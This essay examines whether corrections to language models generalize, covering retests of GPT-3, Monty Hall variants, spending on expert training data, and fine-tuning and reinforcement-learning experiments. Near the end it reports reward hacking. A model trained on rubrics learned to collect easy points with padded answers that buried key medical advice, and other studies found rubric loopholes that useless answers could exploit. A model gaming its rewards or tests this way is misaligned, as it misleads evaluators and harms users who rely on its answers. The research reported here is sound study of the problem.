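This problem with retesting came up in a dispute a few months later. In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that critics keep mistaking temporary failures for permanent limits. He gave an advanced version of GPT-3 nine prompts that Marcus had shown GPT-2 failing, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he graded. He then tried prompts from Davis and Marcus's 2020 article that the original GPT-3 had failed, and gave the newer version 4.5 out of 6. He also tried a similar example each time to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's prompts by hand, and concluded that it had not. He expected larger models to go on fixing such mistakes.

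Marcus granted in his reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, that the models had become more likely to answer correctly. But he held that general problems remained, such as poor reasoning about physical objects and other people, because the models still had no real understanding of the world. He added that OpenAI, which kept its training data secret, might have included his examples in it.

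Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran the whole set from their 2020 article, including the prompts that GPT-3 had originally got right:

| Year | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

(The 2020 total is larger because they ran almost every example at two settings.)

They pointed out that Alexander could detect only improvement, because he had tested only prompts that the earlier model had failed. Some answers had got worse. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly worked out that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, seven remain, but in 2022 it answered five. A rise of five percentage points in samples this small could easily be due to chance. The newer model did give far fewer bizarre answers, but under their strict grading this mostly didn't raise its score.

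Neither retest shows that size was responsible. By 2022 OpenAI had added human feedback and newer training text, so the 2020 and 2022 versions of GPT-3 differ in several ways.

The dispute led Marcus to offer a bet that he and Davis could find many reasoning failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. It also led Alexander to bet a reader called Vitor that image generators would stop confusing the elements of a complicated picture within three years, and in 2025 he announced that he had won. That result supports his view that specific failures tend to disappear, but it concerns pictures and doesn't show why the failures disappeared.

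Both men expected new models to fix many known failures and critics to find new ones. They disagreed about whether the remaining failures show that language models lack an ability they can never acquire. Alexander gave the same kind of questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right compared with GPT-3's 63%, and he doubted that anyone would say the child lacked a model of the world. Neither man measured the failure rate on questions that people actually ask, which would have been more useful for judging whether to trust a model on unanticipated prompts.

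### Monty Hall with two doors

In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens a different one to reveal a goat. The player wins the car two times in three by switching to the remaining door. If there are n doors and the host opens one, the first choice is wrong with probability (n − 1)/n, and the n − 2 other closed doors share that probability equally:

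P(win by switching to a given door) = (n − 1) / (n(n − 2))

This gives 3/8 for four doors, 4/15 for five and 9/80 for ten.

Smith reported in Mind Matters in March 2025 that ChatGPT had once failed the Monty Hall problem when he changed the number of doors, but that its GPT-4o mini model now solved it with four, five and ten. He then tried two doors. If the player picks door 1 and the host shows a goat behind door 2, the car must be behind door 1, and switching always loses. GPT-4o mini gave the chance of winning by switching as 1/2. Smith inferred that post-training had taught the model a chain of calculations that it applied without understanding, and he predicted that trainers would soon fix the two-door version too.

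He had no direct evidence of where the calculations came from. Even if he was right, a method that works for four, five and ten doors is a general rule, which is more than a patch. The formula fails at n = 2, where it divides by zero because there is no other closed door. GPT-4o mini's improvement extended well beyond one version of the puzzle, but the model failed on a case where the usual reasoning no longer applied. This supports the weak reading of the critics' argument and counts against the strong one.

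Gelman was more optimistic about such repairs in *Retroactively Validated Hype*, a blog post from January 2026. He wrote that companies respond to published failures with something more general than a patch for the Monty Hall problem. His readers retested another of Smith's examples, a version of chess in which knights and bishops swap starting squares and moves. The result is ordinary chess with the two pieces' names switched, but OpenAI's o1 model had described it as a new and more complex game. One reader reported that GPT-5.2, in the mode that reasons at length before answering, immediately recognized it as ordinary chess. Another found that Google's Gemini 3 failed in its fast mode but recognized the mistake when asked to try again in its thinking mode. That suggests the extra reasoning helped, but that reader warned that the puzzle was already online, so newer training data might have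 helped too.

### The possum and the Band-Aids

Smith reports his best-documented test of a suspected patch in Mind Matters. He had asked GPT-5 to draw a possum with five body parts labeled, and four of the labels were wrong. When he gave Gemini 3 the same prompt, all the labels were right. They were right again the next day, although there were six of them. Smith suspected a patch, so he varied the prompt. Gemini failed when he asked for a possum with six labels, a kangaroo, a rabbit, and then the six-label possum again. One label read "sensitive vibarisaie", apparently a garbled version of vibrissae, the scientific name for whiskers.

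This stopped looking like good evidence of a patch when Smith returned to the original prompt and Gemini got it wrong twice. He concluded that post-training may still be fragile, but also that random variation makes the models hard to test.

In total, Gemini succeeded in two of four attempts at the original prompt and none of four attempts at the variations. If the wording made no difference, both successes would fall on the original prompt 21% of the time (6 in 28), so the results could easily be chance. Both successes came before all the failures, so a change in Google's software could also explain the results. If Google had trained Gemini on the prompt, the training had not made the answer reliable.

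Marks's Band-Aid examples in Mind Matters are weaker evidence. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT for a picture of a toothless woman driving a Ferrari with no elephants, and the result showed four elephants and a woman with a full set of teeth. In 2025 the elephants were gone, but the woman still had teeth. He calls this a Band-Aid on "no elephants", but a better image generator could also explain the change. In another example, models used to complete "John's mother had three children. Their names were Snap, Crackle and…" with "Pop", and now complete it with "John".

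His third example comes from Smith's February 2023 article in Mind Matters, in which ChatGPT answered that Russia had sent about 49 bears into space. The answer listed some of the bears' names, including Belka and Strelka, who were Soviet space dogs, and cited an invented National Geographic article. Models now answer that Russia has sent no bears into space. Smith also wrote this in his article, so a later model could have learned it there.

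### The goat after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne's main example of a repair through new text is a version of Monty Hall that the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT in 2023. The doors were made of glass, so the player could see the car, but ChatGPT still recommended switching. About a year later, models got it right. Collins and Thorne presume that people had discussed the puzzle online or that someone had inserted the answer by hand.

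However, one of their own tests fits this explanation poorly. Collins kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, which would presumably reveal where the goats were. ChatGPT handled this perfectly. Little text about this version probably existed, so whatever ChatGPT had learned from the glass doors apparently carried over to a different clue. Collins and Thorne admit that how it did this "remains a puzzle".

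They wanted a version that nobody had discussed, so in late April 2025 they asked 20 models about survivors of an apocalypse who agree to play the Monty Hall game. The contestant picks box A, and the host opens box C to reveal a goat. All 20 models recommended switching to box B. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that a survivor might prefer a goat to a car.

Collins and Thorne also collected 14 replies from people and kept ten, all of which raised the possibility that the goat was now worth more. The ten replies didn't agree on what to do. Someone who wants a goat should take the one in box C, if the rules allow it. Otherwise they should stay with box A, which has a 2/3 chance of containing a goat, compared with 1/3 for box B.

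Of the four people excluded, two gave short answers without an explanation and two got caught up in disputing the solution to the original puzzle. Even if all four count as having missed the point, 10 of 14 people mentioned it, compared with 0 of 20 models. If the answers were independent and the groups did not really differ, all ten mentions would come from people only about once in 131,000 times.

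But the answers were not independent. Six of the 20 models came from OpenAI and four from Google, and models from one company probably share much of their training. The people also had an advantage, because Collins and Thorne first explained the original puzzle and its solution to them, while the models received only the new prompt. Someone who has just read the standard version will naturally look for what has changed.

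The wording is a bigger problem, because the survivors "agreed to play the Monty Hall game", and the aim of that game is to win the car. A survivor might also want a car after an apocalypse, for shelter or parts. The models gave a reasonable answer to an ambiguous question, whereas recommending a switch when the car is visible through glass is wrong. A fairer test would mention that the survivors are starving and have no fuel. Still, the models all followed the familiar interpretation without questioning it, which could matter when a user leaves an important circumstance implicit.

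The result also applies to models from April 2025, which companies have since replaced with much stronger ones. Collins and Thorne predicted that models would handle the prompt differently within a year or two, once people had written about it or developers had added the answer. But anyone who thinks models are getting better at reasoning would predict the same change, so a later success on this prompt would not show which explanation was right.

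### How to tell the explanations apart

A critic can rule out chance with fairly little effort by asking each question many times. A model with a 25% chance of answering a question correctly will get it right at least eight times out of ten in only about one of every 2,400 sets of ten attempts. The critic should also repeat the questions on the old model, if the company still offers it, because its original wrong answer may have been bad luck.

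New variations, written in advance and kept private, help with the other explanations:

| Explanation | Published question | Private variations | Old model, asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted correction that is only a patch | Improves | Little change | As before |
| General update | Improves | Improve about as much | As before |
| New text | Improves | Improve if the published discussion covers the same idea | As before, unless it can search the web |
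| Chance | No lasting change | No lasting change | As good as the new model |

New training text and a targeted correction can be hard for outsiders to tell apart, because both may improve a model's answer to the published question without changing its answers to distant variations. Dates sometimes distinguish the two, as they did for GPT-3. If a model's training text ends before anyone published the question, the model cannot have learned the answer from public discussion of it.

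A randomized test would be more informative. A critic could write 90 questions of the same kind and divide them at random into three groups of 30. The critic would ask the company's chatbot the questions in the first group and report every mistake, but never publish those questions. The critic would post the second group online with correct answers, without asking any model those questions, and would keep the third group private.

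After the company's next release, the critic would ask both the old and new models all 90 questions, ten times each, with web search turned off. If the new model did better on the first group than on the third, the company had probably used the reports. If it did better on the second group than on the third, that would suggest it had learned from the published text, although the company might have trained on that text deliberately. If answers improved equally across all three groups, the cause was a general update. The critic could use each set of questions only once, because the final test would reveal all 90 to the company.

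## What heavy spending on experts says about generalization

Outsiders rarely know which answers an AI company has corrected, but they can estimate how much the industry pays for corrections. Smith treats the need for so much expert work as a reason to distrust the models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the related argument that laboratories would not buy so much practice for models that learned the way people do.

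### The market for expert data

Mercor recruits experts for OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. It says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, beSpacific's extract from an article in The Verge and New York Magazine. Angelo reports that in January 2026 Mercor claimed on its website that it paid experts about $2 million a day, at an average of $86 an hour.

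The daily total has probably grown a good deal since. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, about 91% of it from AI model developers. By June, revenue was running at $2 billion a year. About two-thirds of revenue goes to the contractors, which implies payments of roughly $3.7 million a day. If Mercor meets its year-end forecast, daily payments will pass $5 million. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

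Pay varies widely by profession. In October 2026 recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a condensed matter physicist and up to $120 for a software engineer, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor's listings in January started at $10, for bilingual experts.

Many of these experts write rubrics, while others write example answers or help build practice environments, such as a copy of a shopping website where a model can attempt tasks. The work can be very specific. In the June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel mentions listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. beSpacific quotes another listing for experts in "North American early to mid-teen humor".

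Another supplier, Scale AI, says it has more than 700,000 graduates. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Data Factory*, an interview with the chief executive of Labelbox, puts each leading Western laboratory's spending on training data at over a billion dollars a year. Labelbox sells such data, so it benefits if people believe that everyone is buying it.

Laboratories seldom publish their own totals. OpenAI's count of 700,000 replies reviewed by physicians gives some idea of the scale but not the cost. In *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, an August 2026 debate with Patel, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, guessed that laboratories spend 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure had reached almost $40 billion a year by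 the third quarter of 2026. If Greenblatt's ratio holds for Anthropic, it would spend $2–4 billion a year on data.

Greenblatt takes the ratio as a sign that expert data is not the main driver of progress. Patel replies that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. By this reasoning, neither a small share of the budget nor a large bill proves how much experts matter.

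### Patel's argument

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, makes an argument that comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. A learner that generalized as people do would not need to rehearse each skill in advance.
2. Laboratories pay for their models to rehearse one skill after another.
3. Therefore, their models do not generalize as people do.

Patel illustrates this with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. The researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and that a laboratory could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this overlooked why human workers are valuable, which is that nobody has to build a new training program for the way one particular lab prepares its slides, and then another for the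 next small task.

The spending shows only what laboratories believe about their models. Those beliefs are some evidence, since laboratories see test results that outsiders don't, but they could be buying data for other reasons. Patel was also making a different argument, that human-level AI is further off than enthusiasts think. A model can fall well short of human learning and still give reliable answers.

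He quotes Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who urges people to see billions of dollars of expert work behind rising test scores. The original post, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), compares current models to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth. That child does well on new questions similar to those it practised. The comparison therefore assumes some transfer, which supports the weak reading of the critics' argument but not the strong one.

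Millidge admitted he had little detailed evidence and suggested an experiment to provide some. Patel and Jerry Han, a college student, later ran a small version. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes how they trained small models on different combinations of data collections and model designs from 2019 to 2025. The newest data cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while the newest design cut it by a factor of only 3.7. This supports Millidge's view that data matters more than most people assume. But the better data consisted mainly of better-chosen web pages, and Patel and Han did not test material written by experts.

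In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, offered a possible explanation for the spending. He said in Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that they did well on hard tests yet made strange mistakes in ordinary work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

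Sutskever suspected that researchers, perhaps without meaning to, choose practice tasks that resemble the tests others will use to judge the model. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. He and Patel both expected a second student, who practises for 100 hours and also does well, to have the better career.

If Sutskever is right, high test scores overstate how well models handle unanticipated prompts. However, he gave no measurements, and his company is betting on a different approach. Opinions still differed in 2026, when models were much stronger. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes generalization from reinforcement learning as still "fairly limited". Greenblatt thinks practice tasks often look very different from real use, but that transfer compensates for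 much of the difference. He points out that models have improved greatly since GPT-4 even at work that software cannot easily check.

### Would a better learner need experts too?

Some professional knowledge isn't written down, which weakens the first premise. Forethought's example is a financial model in Excel. A training collection may include many finished spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst built one, step by step. A person who had read every spreadsheet on the web would lack that record too. So some of what laboratories buy is information that no reader could have had, however well they generalized.

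This explains why laboratories need experts, but not why they need so many when a new employee usually learns from a few colleagues. Patel writes in his June essay that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, though he doesn't explain how he arrived at that number.

People also train for years before anyone trusts them with a patient or a client, but a model needs far more preparation. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while the most advanced models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is 50,000 times as much at 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 times as much at 100 trillion.

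Some people object that evolution gave humans the equivalent of pre-training. Patel answers that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store anything like a large model's weights. He adds that evolution wouldn't explain why a model that has finished pre-training still needs so many teachers for each new skill.

However, a model that needs many examples to learn a skill may still be reliable once it has learned it. Suppose a junior lawyer learns to review a type of contract from 20 examples and a model needs 20,000, but both then review 95% of new contracts correctly. The laboratory would have to pay for much more data, but the client would get equally accurate reviews from either. Patel's evidence is mostly about the number of examples, while the critics' argument is about reliability. Forethought suspects that the two weaknesses are connected, because both leave a model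 weak in fields with little data. If so, the critics' concern is strongest for rare cases and small professions.

There is also a financial reason to teach a skill in advance. Suppose 300 experts each spend 100 hours on one skill at Mercor's average rate of $86 an hour. That costs $2.58 million, or less than 3 cents per conversation if the skill is useful in 100 million conversations. If the model could instead learn the skill from a one-hour explanation, but 100,000 companies each had to provide that hour at the same rate, the total would be $8.6 million. A laboratory might therefore pay the experts even if its model learned extremely well on the job.

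Patel anticipated this objection. He agreed that it makes sense to teach models common tools such as web browsers once for everybody, but replied that most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to a company or situation. In June he accepted that AI companies can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training and still make a profit, because they spread the cost over billions of sessions. That leaves his point about local knowledge, such as how one lab prepares its slides, which no trainer could supply in advance. A user has to put it in the prompt, and the answer then depends on how well the model uses information it has just been given.

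The second premise also has a problem, because some of the money pays experts to write tests rather than for rehearsal. Mercor's experts help create the AI Productivity Index, which covers medicine, law, consulting and investment banking. Angelo reports that GPT-5 had the top score, 64.2%, but got only 59.7% in banking. A company would want tests like these even for a model that generalized perfectly, because it couldn't otherwise find out that the model did. Mercor's reported revenue doesn't separate tests from training material, so it's unclear how much laboratories spend on rehearsal alone.

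### Bringing out abilities the model already has

Another possibility is that much expert work doesn't teach skills at all. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with users. If so, a fairly small set of good examples should be enough, and *LIMA* used about a thousand.

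The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is too strong as stated. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay on Lambert's blog Interconnects, agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model's behavior substantially, but says the gains often don't extend to harder tasks. It also cites a later paper, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, as evidence that post-training can teach new skills. But it is hard to know which skills are new, since the pre-training text may already have contained them. The essay therefore keeps to the milder elicitation view of post-training. In one of its examples, better post-training raised a small model's average test score from 35 to 48 with almost no change to its pre-training.

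On this view, paying lawyers to write example answers doesn't show that the model knew no law. But it would still be a weakness if the model needed separate examples for every profession before it used what it knew. Someone who asked about a field without such examples would get worse answers than the model could give.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known evidence that a model can improve without human example answers in post-training. DeepSeek trained a base model directly with reinforcement learning, using software to check the final answers to problems in fields such as mathematics. The model learned to reason at length before answering. Its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added some example answers when it trained R1. Interconnects says more generally that a few thousand automatically checked problems can raise mathematical ability well above what millions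 of example solutions achieved.

People still contributed to these results, since the pre-training text was full of human reasoning, but nobody had to demonstrate each solution. This suggests that the demand for experts partly reflects a shortage of automatic checks. According to beSpacific, AI companies turned to professionals for detailed criteria because financial analysis and advertising copy have no objective test. An expert who writes a rubric for a financial report supplies the missing check, which the model might need even if it could already write a good report some of the time.

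### Why a laboratory would not pay for pure patches

The spending is also evidence against the strong reading of the critics' argument. If Mercor's 30,000 experts each worked 20 hours a week and corrected one prompt an hour, they would correct about 31 million prompts a year. There are billions of sessions to cover, and most prompts are worded differently, so the money would be poorly spent if each correction fixed only its own prompt. Laboratories are more likely to pay if they expect each correction to improve many answers that no expert will see.

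A laboratory might still buy patches to raise its scores on well-known tests, as Sutskever's suspicion would suggest. Higher scores would have some commercial value even if the patches did nothing for users. But the AA-Omniscience results suggest that patches for individual published questions add little.

Laboratories would not pay lawyers $400 an hour if feedback from physicians had already taught their models everything they needed for legal work. The most natural reading is that feedback generalizes to many other prompts within a field, but less well to other fields. This is close to Kruer's position, although the spending doesn't show how large his "small neighborhood" is.

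Growth in spending is even harder to interpret. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) argues that demand for specialized knowledge increases as models become more capable. Foody is Mercor's chief executive, so this is partly a sales pitch. It could still be true, either because models keep failing in each new field or because they have become good enough that companies want to use them for harder and more valuable work. Greenblatt thinks that undoing the last two doublings of expert data would not have made a huge difference, because laboratories now know better which practice tasks to build and use AI to build many of them.

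A laboratory might pay for legal feedback that raises one model's accuracy from 60% to 90%, or for feedback that raises another model's from 97% to 98%, which removes a third of the remaining errors. The two improvements could cost the same, but a client with an unusual case would be much safer with the second model.

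## Training experiments: how far a correction carries

Heavy spending suggests that laboratories expect corrections to carry over to other prompts, but only experiments that control the training data can show whether they do. In these experiments, how far a correction carries depends heavily on what the training taught. Isolated facts carry over worst, while habits, including bad ones, carry over much better.

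### A fact learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them. One sentence identified a Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". The researchers paraphrased each fact 30 times but always kept the name and the description in the same order. They then asked newly worded questions in both orders:

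| Order in the training sentences | Right answers, same order | Right answers, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.)

This failure is called the reversal curse. The training carried over to new wording, so GPT-3 had learned more than a fixed string of text. But when a question gave only the description, GPT-3 assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. In the gradient account of transfer, that corresponds to a dot product of about zero. Larger models did no better. Including other facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that such sentences can be reversed, didn't help either.

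GPT-4 had a similar weakness with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent for 79% of the questions, but when the researchers gave it those parents and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. This evidence is weaker because outsiders don't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid discussing private individuals. But Meta's base Llama models, which had no such training, showed the same pattern.

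The reversal curse affects only what a model recalls from its weights. If the prompt contains the original sentence, GPT-4 can reverse it easily. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also points out that failing to reverse a sentence is a mistake only when a valid inverse exists. "Ibuprofen is a painkiller" does not imply that any given painkiller is ibuprofen, so a model that reversed every sentence would make new mistakes.

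The likely cause is that most language models learn only to predict what comes next. A sentence in which A comes before B trains the model to produce B after A, but not A after B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model that learns to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and this also helped a great deal.

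These remedies may be less general than they look. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied two of them on four reversal tests. Reversal worked only when training had explicitly required the model to predict the missing name. Measurements inside the models suggested that they stored the two directions separately rather than as a single fact they could use either way. If so, the remedy amounts to a second correction, as critics such as Smith would expect.

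### A changed fact and its consequences

Researchers can also edit a model, adjusting its weights to change one fact, such as a person's nationality from American to British. Other answers should then change too, including which passport the person can hold. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a test of whether they do. Prominent editing methods often failed it, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked best.

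According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), edited models did worst on questions that combine the new fact with another one, such as a question about the capital of a person's country of citizenship. Accuracy fell further as the number of steps rose from two to four. Some of that decline would occur without any edit, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

*ChainEdit* (2025) describes logical consequences as the hardest kind for edited models. It also describes work by Qin and colleagues (2024), who studied helpful ripple effects by comparing the gradient of the edited fact with the gradients of related facts, which is essentially the comparison in the warfarin example.

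Editing is a harsh test of expert correction. Its methods aim to change one fact and leave everything else alone, so their narrow effect is partly intended. Post-training usually draws on thousands of examples, and a laboratory can include examples that cover the consequences of a corrected fact.

### The same text in training and in the prompt

The prompt's advantage in these studies led Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) to compare prompting and fine-tuning directly in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the same documents in its prompt, then asked it multiple-choice questions.

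On the invented celebrities from the reversal curse experiment, the model scored nearly 100% with the documents in its prompt and nearly 0% after fine-tuning. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it chose names it had learned to produce as answers during training, whatever the question.

In a more realistic test by Lampinen and colleagues, however, the fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversals, though still worse than with the articles in its prompt. The researchers took real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects and spread them over 2,200 short articles. They replaced the important words with nonsense so that the model couldn't draw on its earlier training. Dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". They suggest that related facts gave the model another way to reach the answer. A model that has learned that birds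 include eagles may not be able to reverse this directly, but it may also have learned that eagles have wings, which suggests that they are birds.

Medicine and law are more like this connected body of facts than a list of unrelated celebrities. Pre-training text probably describes warfarin's interactions starting from either drug, and gives reasons for them. The hardest questions were about categories for which the training articles stated only the larger group they belonged to. Even putting the articles in the prompt barely helped with those questions.

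Lampinen and colleagues also helped fine-tuning generalize further by having a language model write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the documents, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set often matched or beat putting the documents in the prompt. A laboratory could treat an expert's correction in the same way. One sentence from a pharmacist about warfarin and ibuprofen could become statements about each drug, their brand names and the signs of bleeding. How widely a correction applies therefore depends partly on what the developer does with it before training. But the model may draw a false inference, which training would then reinforce.

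The experiments used only one model, which is now old and did not reason at length before answering. The nonsense words may also have hurt its performance. A model that does reason at length might recall a fact in the order it learned it, write it down, and then reverse it as it would any other text in its context.

### Learning when to abstain

Training can also teach a model what to do when it doesn't know a fact. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. To find out which questions were unfamiliar, they had the base model answer each one 12 times and counted the errors. They then trained three copies:

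| Training answers | Behavior on unfamiliar new questions |
|---|---|
| The right answer to every question | Mostly wrong answers |
| The right answer to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | Mostly "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned at random | Abstained about as often as on familiar questions |

The copy in the second row had learned to abstain when it lacked the knowledge to answer, and it did so even on questions that nobody had labeled. The random version shows that practising the words "I don't know" isn't enough to teach this.

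Kang and colleagues explain this as a kind of blind guess. When a model has no knowledge that links a question to its answer, fine-tuning can still lower the loss by teaching it which answers are common for such questions. They tested this with multiple-choice questions, arranging the training data so that B was the right answer to half of the unfamiliar questions and C to the other half. As new questions became less familiar, the model's probabilities moved toward 50% each for B and C, even when the right answer was A or D.

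Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In one version, a right answer earned 2 points, a wrong answer lost 3, and abstaining earned nothing, so answering raised the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 60%. That model increasingly abstained on unfamiliar questions. In another version, abstaining also lost 3 points, so guessing could never score lower than abstaining, and the model guessed. This supports the argument by Kalai and colleagues that grading determines whether models guess.

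Reward models can also guess when they score unfamiliar replies. When all the unfamiliar replies in a reward model's training data were correct, it learned to rate unfamiliar replies as correct, including false ones. Such a model might give a high score to any confident statement about an obscure drug.

These results suggest that caution can transfer to new questions much better than facts do. However, the test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so they asked about new facts in a familiar format. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model that learned to abstain on trivia would also abstain on a question about an unfamiliar tax rule.

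### Imitation and reinforcement learning

The training method may also affect how far an improvement carries. Kirk and colleagues (2023) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback on summarizing and following instructions. Reinforcement learning generalized better to new kinds of input but made the model's answers less varied. A 2024 survey, *RLHF Deciphered*, describes the same strengths and weaknesses.

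*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). In one experiment, a model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL improved the model's results under the new rule, while SFT made them worse.

A medical experiment supports the first half of that title. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on answers to 3,000 HealthBench questions. GPT-5.1 wrote these answers after being given the physicians' rubrics. Qwen3-4B's score on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other HealthBench questions showed no lasting improvement.

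*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found nearly the opposite in another experiment with Qwen3-4B. The researchers tested models on criteria that physicians had written and that the training had not used:

| Training on medical questions | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| None | 54.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, adding up rubric points | 26.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, with criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 36.8 |

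Reinforcement learning had raised the model's score on the ordinary type of rubric from 26.6 to 32.1 by teaching it to collect easy points. In a separate check, the researchers edited answers to see what the rubrics rewarded. Naming one more medical item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. The trained model showed the same pattern on new questions. When told that a baby had a fever, it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried.

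Reinforcement learning did better in science. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of difficult multiple-choice questions, supervised fine-tuning lowered the larger Qwen3-8B's score from 42.9% to 31.0%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 49.8%. So neither method generalizes better in every case. Reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior on many tasks beyond those it was trained on, which helps only if the reward measures the right thing.

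In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap between a model's performance on its training prompts and on new prompts of the same sort has an upper limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Four times as much feedback would halve the limit. The proof assumes a simple reward model and requires the training data to cover the features that the reward depends on. If the reward depends on a patient's age but all the training prompts concern adults, more of the same feedback won't help with children.

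### Expert rubrics outside their own field

If feedback from physicians teaches a model only about medicine, it should barely improve the model's legal or financial work. Several recent studies have tested this by training a model with rubrics in one field and grading it in another.

After their attempt at supervised fine-tuning failed, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on 7,034 medical questions. GPT-5.1 drafted the rubrics from physicians' choices between pairs of answers, and 111 physicians revised them. The model's score on the hard part of HealthBench rose from 5.2% to 22.9%. Its score on Arena-Hard, a collection of difficult prompts from many fields, rose from 15.0% to 39.7%, and its creative writing score rose from 13.2% to 55.3%.

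Training on medical rubrics probably taught the model to follow requests more closely and organize its answers better, rather than how to write fiction. Language-model judges also tend to score longer answers higher, which may account for some of the gain. The model's medical reasoning improved much less, from 39.2% to 46.1%, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that the training mainly made answers more helpful and safer.

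They also condensed the physicians' rubrics into 119 general principles, such as telling users when to seek emergency care, and used these to write new rubrics for the same questions. A model trained with the new rubrics scored 24.4% on the hard part of HealthBench, slightly more than with the physicians' own rubrics. In another test, which used a fixed amount of computing, training on more questions worked better than repeating fewer of them. This suggests that broad coverage still matters, even though improvements carry over.

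*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test across professions. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on medical tasks and rubrics written by language models, then tested it with rubrics written by experts. Nearly all the original training rubrics had loopholes. To repair a rubric, the researchers had a model write a useless answer that earned as many points as possible, then added criteria that favored an honest answer over it.

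| Test | Before training | Original rubrics | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (HealthBench Professional) | 37.4 | 39.2 | 51.6 |
| Finance and law (PRBench Hard) | 18.9 | 20.1 | 25.5 |
| Science, finance and consulting (ProfBench) | 34.5 | 39.2 | 42.5 |

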